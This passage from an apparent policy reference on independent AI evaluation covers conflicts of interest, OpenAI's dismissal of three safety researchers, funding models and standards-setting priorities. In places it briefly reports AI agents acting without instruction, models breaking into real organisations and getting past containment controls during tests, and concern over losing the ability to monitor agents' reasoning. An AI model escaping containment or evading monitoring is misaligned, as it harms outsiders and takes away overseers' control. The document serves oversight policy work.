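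Accenture, by contrast, doesn't need Anthropic's goodwill to survive, but it does plenty of business with the company. It promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms. It is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. As a customer, Accenture is not strictly a third party. It has reason to want Claude to be safe because it uses Claude itself, and to want other firms to believe Claude is safe because it promotes Anthropic's tools to them.

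The arrangement is hard to reconcile with the letter published the same day, because promoting a developer's products and being the largest customer for one of them count as significant commercial business on any ordinary reading. NPR found that neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release. Full disclosure would have helped, but readers would still have had to guess how much the sales relationship affected the evaluators' judgement.

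### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the outside investigators' contact.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives the researchers' accounts. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated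 warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang wrote that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had needed that access for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach went beyond what their public letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also told NPR that each of the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

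The public evidence isn't enough to determine who is right. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and the researchers' accounts rest largely on conversations without a written record. Both sides could also be partly right, since an employee who works closely with evaluators has more chances to break a rule about confidential information, especially a vague one.

Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor in November. The three also warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, which is harder to rule out. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, an employee who believes Korbak has a reason to keep quiet about something odd they have seen. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect employees, and would protect the company's secrets better than judging disclosures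 afterwards.

### Who should pay

The Forum's letter allows a developer to pay an evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings, but a fixed fee can still create pressure. Suppose an evaluator earns a fixed $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract immediately by 30 percentage points, the report costs the evaluator $3 million on average (0.3 × $10 million).

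Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that finance has already shown how evaluators can fail when the companies they examine pay them. Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans together and paid credit-rating agencies to grade the bundles. If an agency hesitated to give the top grade, the bank could hire a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government certification, but they would lose fees immediately if a bank left, while any penalty for a bad rating was likely to come years later. Scholl also notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000 in one case.

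Scholl chose these cases because the checks failed, so they can't show how often paid auditors get things wrong. But they suggest that the freedom to switch raters did as much damage as the payment itself. Financial regulation has partly separated payment from the choice of auditor. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the job of appointing a listed company's auditor and setting its pay to a committee of independent directors instead of managers. The company still pays, but the act bars the auditor from selling it several kinds of consulting. It also bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. AEF-1's employment question has no equivalent of that last rule.

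| Who pays | Who could punish an unwelcome finding | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer, by hiring someone else | Large. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years |
| A pool of developers | No single developer, but the members together could | Potentially large, but still a proposal |
| Government | Politicians who control the budget | $10 million a year for the US institute |
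| Philanthropy | Donors, who may own shares in a developer | Unpredictable |
| Insurers | The insurer, though it loses money if it ignores a real risk it covers | Depends on developers buying enough cover |

Anthropic's expected investment averages at least $200 million a year, about 20 times the US institute's annual budget, so the least independent source currently has by far the most money. Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

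Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a pool, an AI Assessment Fund to which frontier companies would contribute. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the initial money. A common fund would make it harder for one company to cut off a critic's funding. But the Frontier Model Forum represents AI developers, and members of a voluntary fund could leave together if they disliked the results. A compulsory levy would prevent that. Either kind of pool would also have to stop developers from choosing their evaluators, because an evaluator that needs a company to choose it has much the same incentive to please that company, whoever pays.

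Philanthropy has filled the gap so far, though the same proposal describes it as too unpredictable and too small to support the field. Still, Adan and colleagues treat a grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts, whereas a developer that provides free computation can withdraw the credits at its discretion.

As supporters of compulsory liability insurance argue, insurers have a direct interest in accurate results, but only for losses up to the policy's limit. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and a disaster costs $100 billion, the insurer bears 1% of the loss. It would therefore have good reason to pay for tests of an AI agent that handles an airline's refunds, and much less reason to pay for tests of extreme risks.

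None of these funding sources guarantees access to the next model. Adan and colleagues looked at twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that evaluators who designed the tests were at most partly independent unless they also controlled the infrastructure. This result follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes the ability to continue without a provider's approval. It still describes METR's position fairly well, because METR chooses its own methods but a developer can end its access to unreleased models.

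### Legal protection for good-faith researchers

Embedded evaluators can negotiate protection before they start. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the contract cover conflicts of interest, legal protection and a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take action against researchers who test in good faith. They also warn that giving the developer too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine the assessment, since a report's independence depends on what material the evaluators can keep.

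Academics who test a model without the company's invitation have no such contract. To test a chatbot's safeguards, a researcher has to attack them, which the company's automated systems can flag as misuse. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, and that this has led to calls for a safe harbour. A useful safe harbour would cover both risks, because a promise not to sue doesn't help a researcher whose account the company has closed. The ban on retaliation in the EU's Code of Practice binds only signatories.

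Good faith needs a definition, or anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. Reasonable tests include whether the researcher reported the flaw privately first, avoided other people's data and stopped once the flaw was clear. A company can waive only its own claims, so no promise from Anthropic could have waived the rights of the outsiders whom Mythos 5 affected during the UK government's test. Only legislation could give researchers wider protection, and it would have to leave such outsiders a remedy.

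### When disclosure is enough

Disclosure works best where readers can check the evidence or find another evaluator's report. If a former OpenAI employee runs a public benchmark on an OpenAI model, anyone who doubts the score can repeat the test. A ban on former employees would also deprive the field of much of its expertise. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary skills will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Disclosing past jobs, friendships, shared offices and donors' shareholdings within a fixed period, such as PNAS's 48 months, seems proportionate. Someone with a closer tie could help design the tests but leave the conclusion to colleagues, as the cardiologists' rule provides.

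Disclosing a conflict of interest helps much less when the evaluator is the only outsider to have seen the evidence. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November assessment, so learning that one evaluator was discussing a job with the company could lower readers' trust but gave them no way to correct the estimate. The case for prohibiting conflicts is therefore strongest for embedded work. Job talks are the easiest place to start, since only one person has to step aside. It is also better to forbid control by any frontier developer, fees that depend on findings, substantial business on the side and a developer's veto over unfavourable conclusions, because readers can't work out how much each of them changed a report.

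Neither disclosure nor prohibition solves the problem of an evaluator depending on a developer for future access. METR has disclosed the incentive this creates but still has it, and no rule can stop an evaluator from wanting to see the next model. The obligation has to fall on the developer, which could commit in advance to providing access to several releases and give up the right to end the arrangement over a finding it dislikes.

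## Which gaps standards should close first

A developer may find it easier to promise evaluators continued access if its rivals have to promise the same, and a standard can state that promise in terms anyone can check. But few people have the expertise to write standards for AI evaluation, and formal committees take years, so it matters which gaps they work on first.

### Who is writing what

In the United States, NIST is trying to give standards committees a head start by writing "zero drafts", detailed proposals that incorporate public comments, and handing them to a standards body. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of NIST slides, Dunietz says the project responds to requests for standards on some topics as soon as possible and for a much wider range of experts to help write them. It is hard to do both because consulting more people usually takes longer.

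One of the two pilot drafts, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It is an outline, on which NIST took comments until September 2025. At the end of July 2026, NIST still listed nothing further for it, although the other draft, on public documentation of models and datasets, had become a full text open for comment. Once the testing draft is ready, NIST will send it to the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. SC 42 can decline the proposal, and if it accepts, NIST will have no more say over the result than a typical contributor.

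The testing document ISO/IEC published in November 2025 applies an older series of software-testing standards to AI, according to ISO (2025). Another part, on assessing the quality and safety of systems that generate text, is at an early stage. ISO records only that a working group has prepared a draft.

In Europe, CEN and CENELEC write the standards that support the AI Act. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023 and that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, so the nearest substitute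 is signing the Code of Practice, which doesn't provide the legal presumption.

The International Network of government institutes holds no formal votes, and its guides are voluntary. The first guide covers automated tests, and the AI Security Institute says the next ones will focus particularly on agents.

### From draft to agreed standard

AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* divides the usual process for developing a standard into six stages, starting with a proposal that must show why the work is needed. At ISO, experts then write a working draft, the committee comments on it, and every national member gets three months to vote. ISO approves the draft if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

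*Opplæringstrinn II*, training material from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge, gives up to 36 months for ISO's default path and as little as nine for the shortest, which goes straight from the proposal to the national vote. The AI testing document probably took longer. The Genorma catalogue lists a project with a closely matching description that entered the programme in February 2022, and if that was the same project, it took 45 months. The result was a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing, rather than a full international standard.

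European standards for the AI Act require extra steps. The Commission must make a formal request before drafting starts, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it reflects the law accurately. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission can submit the standard for listing in the Official Journal only after this check. For general-purpose models, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030, because the Commission wanted to learn from the Code of Practice first.

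Speeding up standards work can make it less open. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A complainant had told the European Ombudsman that the public could not see the agendas or minutes of the committee concerned, and had raised concerns about its membership. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The complaint matters because harmonised standards form part of EU law.

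### Two proposals for a dedicated body

In 2024, researchers proposed an EU taskforce on evaluation standards for general-purpose AI. They argued that the EU was then the only jurisdiction with the power to regulate how developers evaluate these models, and that a taskforce could adapt its advice as the risks changed. The EU instead relied on the Code of Practice and the AI Office. In July 2026, the AI Office held a single workshop on evaluators' qualifications, which covered a small part of what such a taskforce might have done.

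A 2023 proposal would have brought developers and outside evaluators together in an international consortium to coordinate tests for large-scale risks. No such consortium appears to exist, and its intended members have organised separately: government institutes in the Network, evaluators in the AI Evaluator Forum, and developers in the Frontier Model Forum. NIST's AI Consortium had about 280 members by May 2026, including companies, universities and other organisations, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of its meetings or accomplishments. Developers and evaluators therefore still settle most working conditions in individual contracts.

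### Seven gaps

A standard could address any of these gaps:

- Vocabulary and reporting. NIST's outline makes verification one type of evaluation and testing one method of doing it, while the shared wording proposed earlier keeps verification separate. Reports also come in incompatible formats.
- Access and time. The minimum of 20 business days appears only in voluntary documents, with exceptions.
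- Independence. AEF-1 forbids control by the developer but leaves most other conflicts to disclosure.
- Validity. Guides tell evaluators to give evidence that a test measures what it should, without saying how much is enough.
- Containment. NIST and two US security agencies have issued ten voluntary practices for agents that act without instruction during training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Developers should, for instance, confirm containment before letting agents resume work. The practices are mainly about managing incidents and don't set a minimum level of security for a test environment.
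- Competence. The AI Office has a draft system for scoring evaluators, which does not yet bind anyone.
- The link from results to decisions. Apart from China's content tests, few rules state which result should delay a release.

### Four claims to go first

Canada's AI Safety Institute makes a good case for closing the gaps in reporting first. Its essay *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry ministry, ISED, says evaluators should at least state the intent of the measurement, the method, the exact model or system and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. These details affect how people should interpret a score. For example, if a general-knowledge test asks who is prime minister of Canada, readers need to know when the answer key was written.

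Developers can improve their reporting before better tests exist, and good reporting makes bad tests easier to spot. In 2025, researchers proposed STREAM, a more specific reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. It lists what developers should report, including how they elicited the model's abilities and how well people did on the same tasks.

An obvious objection to full reporting is that a full report on a jailbreak also shows readers how to carry it out. ISED proposes giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The public would learn how evaluators built and checked a dangerous dataset without seeing its contents, government institutes could see more, and the developer would learn which weaknesses it has to fix. This is workable, but the public would have to trust someone else's reading of the most serious findings.

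Evaluators have reason to put working conditions first. SecureBio had four days with Astra, and even a perfect account of that work could not make up for the tests it had no time to run. France's evaluation institute suggests starting with light tests and looking further only if they give a signal. This is sensible when time is short, but light tests will give no signal of abilities that appear only after long elicitation. Standard working conditions would help more, though evaluators who write them would still need developers to grant them.

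Government institutes have mostly begun with measurement. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) summarises NIST's view that common benchmark practices rest on unstated assumptions and mix up different measures of performance. Giving evaluators more time to run such benchmarks would produce more numbers that nobody can interpret. In May 2026, NIST assigned one group in its consortium to list the gaps and open questions in evaluation science.

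Making everything else wait for that work would be a mistake, because measurement research has no natural end date. Some of its questions also depend on access. For example, researchers need a company's records to learn whether a test predicts how agents behave inside that company.

The argument for starting with accreditation draws on Brundage and colleagues, who want a body to supervise auditors. In other industries, an accreditation body checks a laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for the competence of testing laboratories, and recognises the laboratory for a stated list of tests. NIST already runs a laboratory accreditation programme. Accreditation could make developers more willing to share secrets with evaluators, and it would help regulators and customers who can't judge an evaluator's skill. Developers would also find it harder to use the exception in the EU's Code for companies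 that fail to find a qualified evaluator.

But an accreditor needs standards to assess evaluators against. It could now check an evaluator's security, record-keeping and conflict-of-interest rules, and perhaps whether the evaluator can run automated benchmarks. It would struggle to certify skill at drawing out a system's dangerous abilities, since experts have not agreed how much effort to draw them out is enough. If it based its standards on today's leading evaluators, it might also shut out newcomers with better methods.

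### Should standards wait?

All four orders assume that someone should be writing standards now. One reason to doubt this is that a test can become obsolete before its standard comes out. In *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, Black, Arbeid and colleagues write that the UK institute wants some confidence that models won't "saturate" a new test, or score so high that it stops being useful, within 12 to 24 months. If a committee adopted such a test on its first day and took ISO's default 36 months to publish the standard, the test would probably have been useless for a year or more by then.

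Developers can also optimise for a fixed test. ISED notes that even if only part of a test is published, a developer could use that part to generate similar training material. It concludes that evaluators can substantially reduce this risk only by withholding a large share of the questions, as NIST's testing programme already does. Secret questions make it harder to train for the test, but developers can still concentrate on the announced subjects and neglect others.

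A legal presumption would make an outdated standard worse, because a developer could pass the old test, ignore a newer danger and still be presumed to comply with the law until the Commission withdrew the listing.

NIST accepts much of this reasoning. Its outline does not prescribe methods because the field is changing too fast, many findings about AI are only probabilities, and some goals are too vague to turn into a test. Organisations also evaluate for different purposes, so one method would not suit them all. Like Brundage and colleagues, NIST warns that results go out of date and that parts which work well separately may not work well together. It proposes a general framework for choosing methods instead. A NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), similarly gives organisations a four-stage way to build their own assessments instead of relying on what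 ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests".

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, made the point more precise in its comments on the outline. A program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays takes one kind of input and gives a narrow range of answers, so deciding what to test is fairly easy, but nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might be able to do. Despite this difficulty, the Forum asked NIST for separate guidance on general-purpose AI and wanted that guidance to go into the ISO/IEC process. It also wanted evaluators to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools.

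The case for waiting is strong for fixed question sets and pass marks, but weak for most of the other gaps. A rule that evaluators must disclose who paid them won't become obsolete when a new model comes out, and neither will a rule that someone must check whether a test machine can reach the internet. Waiting can also delay regulation. Missing standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI.

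Galisai (2026) proposes that general European standards set out the process and the evidence a company must produce, while separate profiles for each sector contain the thresholds. This division is useful because a committee could replace a threshold without reopening everything else. But a careless company can easily comply with a general standard, so the standard should at least require facts that an outsider can check.

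### Ranking the gaps

The ranking below scores each gap from 1 to 3 on each of four criteria. The scores are judgements made for this reference, and no standards body has adopted them.

For dependence, a gap gets 3 points if at least three other gaps depend on it, 2 if two do, and 1 otherwise. Readiness means people already know how to write the standard. For harm of delay, a gap gets 3 if people outside the industry could suffer directly, 2 if evaluators would probably reach wrong conclusions, and 1 if the main harm is that readers misunderstand a result. For the last criterion, a gap gets 3 if evaluators and developers could adopt the standard at once, 2 if somebody has to give up money or control, and 1 if the standard probably needs legislation.

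| Gap | Others depend on it | Science is ready | Harm of delay | No new law needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and reporting | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Containment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Access and time | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Independence | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Validity | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Competence | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Link to decisions | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Reporting comes first mainly because outsiders can't enforce rules on access, independence or validity if evaluators don't disclose the relevant facts. Containment scores low on dependence because a committee can write the other standards without it, but models have already broken into real organisations during tests. Its readiness score is 2 because the basic precautions are well known but OpenAI's models got past the controls in place.

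Independence gets the highest readiness score because accounting and medicine have rules that AI evaluators could copy. Validity and competence each score only 1 because experts have not agreed on how much evidence or elicitation is enough.

Some of these scores are debatable. Someone who worries most about a missed biological danger could reasonably give access 3 points for harm, which would tie it with containment. The order also depends on the weights, so the next table doubles the weight of one criterion at a time.

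| Criterion that counts double | Resulting order, with points |
|---|---|
| Others depend on it | Reporting 13; access, containment and validity 10; competence and independence 9; decisions 7 |
| Science is ready | Reporting 13; containment and independence 11; access 10; validity 9; competence 8; decisions 7 |
| Harm of delay | Containment 12; reporting 11; access, independence and validity 10; competence and decisions 9 |
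| No new law needed | Reporting 13; containment 12; validity 11; access and independence 10; competence 9; decisions 7 |

Reporting and containment stay near the top throughout, and containment leads if harm counts double. The middle of the table is much less stable. Validity ties for second place when dependence counts double but falls to fifth when readiness does, so the ranking gives little reason to put the government institutes' priority above or below the evaluators'. The link to decisions would take second place only if harm counted more than three times as much as each other criterion.

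Reporting and containment need different experts, so work on both can start now. The Network is probably the quickest route for reporting. It could include the six-fact declaration in its next guide and later send a tested version to ISO/IEC. A group in NIST's consortium is also writing templates for documenting evaluations, and these could include the same six facts.

The US containment practices are a good start, but they are written for developers, and the UK institute's own incident showed that outside evaluators need such rules too. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident-response guidance. Participants in the workshop behind that plan warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. A standard for test environments should therefore require controls that automatically stop a run, as well as someone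 to watch it.

The link from results to decisions comes last because a committee could not write a sensible pass mark until it had valid tests and a public decision on how much risk to accept. This order does not mean that the link matters least.
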